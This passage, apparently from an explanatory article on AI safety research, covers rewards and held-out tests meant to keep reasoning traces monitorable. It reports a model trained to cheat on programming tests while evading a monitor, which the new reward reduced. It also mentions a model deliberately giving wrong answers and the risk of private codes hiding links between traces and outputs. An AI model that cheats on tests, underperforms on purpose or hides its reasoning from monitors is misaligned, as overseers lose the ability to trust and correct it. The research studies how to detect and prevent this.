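where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to output $i$ after that output's own trace, $\bar p_i$ is the average probability it gives to the same output after each of the traces, and $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.3, about 1.1. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is 0, because the trace reveals nothing about which answer will follow.

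A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links traces to outputs. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace.

In one test they started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. They picked a version that cheated often and rarely admitted it. The control in the last column got a reward for longer traces, and its traces were about as long as those of the model trained with the new reward:

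| | Before | New reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Responses that really solve the task | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheats that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

By these figures, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all responses to 17%. Most of the improvement came from the model writing different traces that led to correct code, rather than from disclosing the same cheats. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheats. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but raised false alarms in 20.1% of other cases.

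These results show that training on traces doesn't have to make them less open. Anwar and colleagues don't know how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

### Tests kept out of training

Whatever reward they use, developers also need a measure of the trace that the reward doesn't include. Yu and colleagues came close to having one when they rewarded either sufficiency or causal importance and saw the other rise too.

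Anwar and colleagues used a separate causal test. They let the model continue from longer and longer parts of a trace, and looked for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by at least ten percentage points. These are the shares of traces with at least one such passage, and the shares of passages that qualify:

| Model and task | Traces, before → after | Passages, before → after |
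|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 41.9% → 45.5% | 29.0% → 27.7% |
| The same model after training for short traces | 37.4% → 41.9% | 26.4% → 30.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgments | 15.0% → 18.0% | 7.3% → 4.3% |

The gains in the middle column are small compared with margins of error of about seven points. Traces also became longer, so each has more chances to contain a passage that matters. In a simpler test that cut traces short, causal influence rose on the programming and customer-service tasks but not on three safety benchmarks. The reward is higher for traces that change the output, so neither test is fully independent of it.

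A held-out test can also give a false alarm. OpenAI tested whether a monitor notices when a model deliberately gives wrong answers, and monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had almost stopped giving wrong answers deliberately, so the test was mostly scoring ordinary mistakes. They now use some of the samples to pick the questions on which the behaviour occurs and the rest to calculate the score, and they report no score if fewer than 10% of the questions qualify.

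OpenAI has said it will publish monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. That would let outsiders see whether monitorability declines. But using the same tests to choose between training runs is a weak form of training pressure, so developers would have to keep some tests out of those choices.
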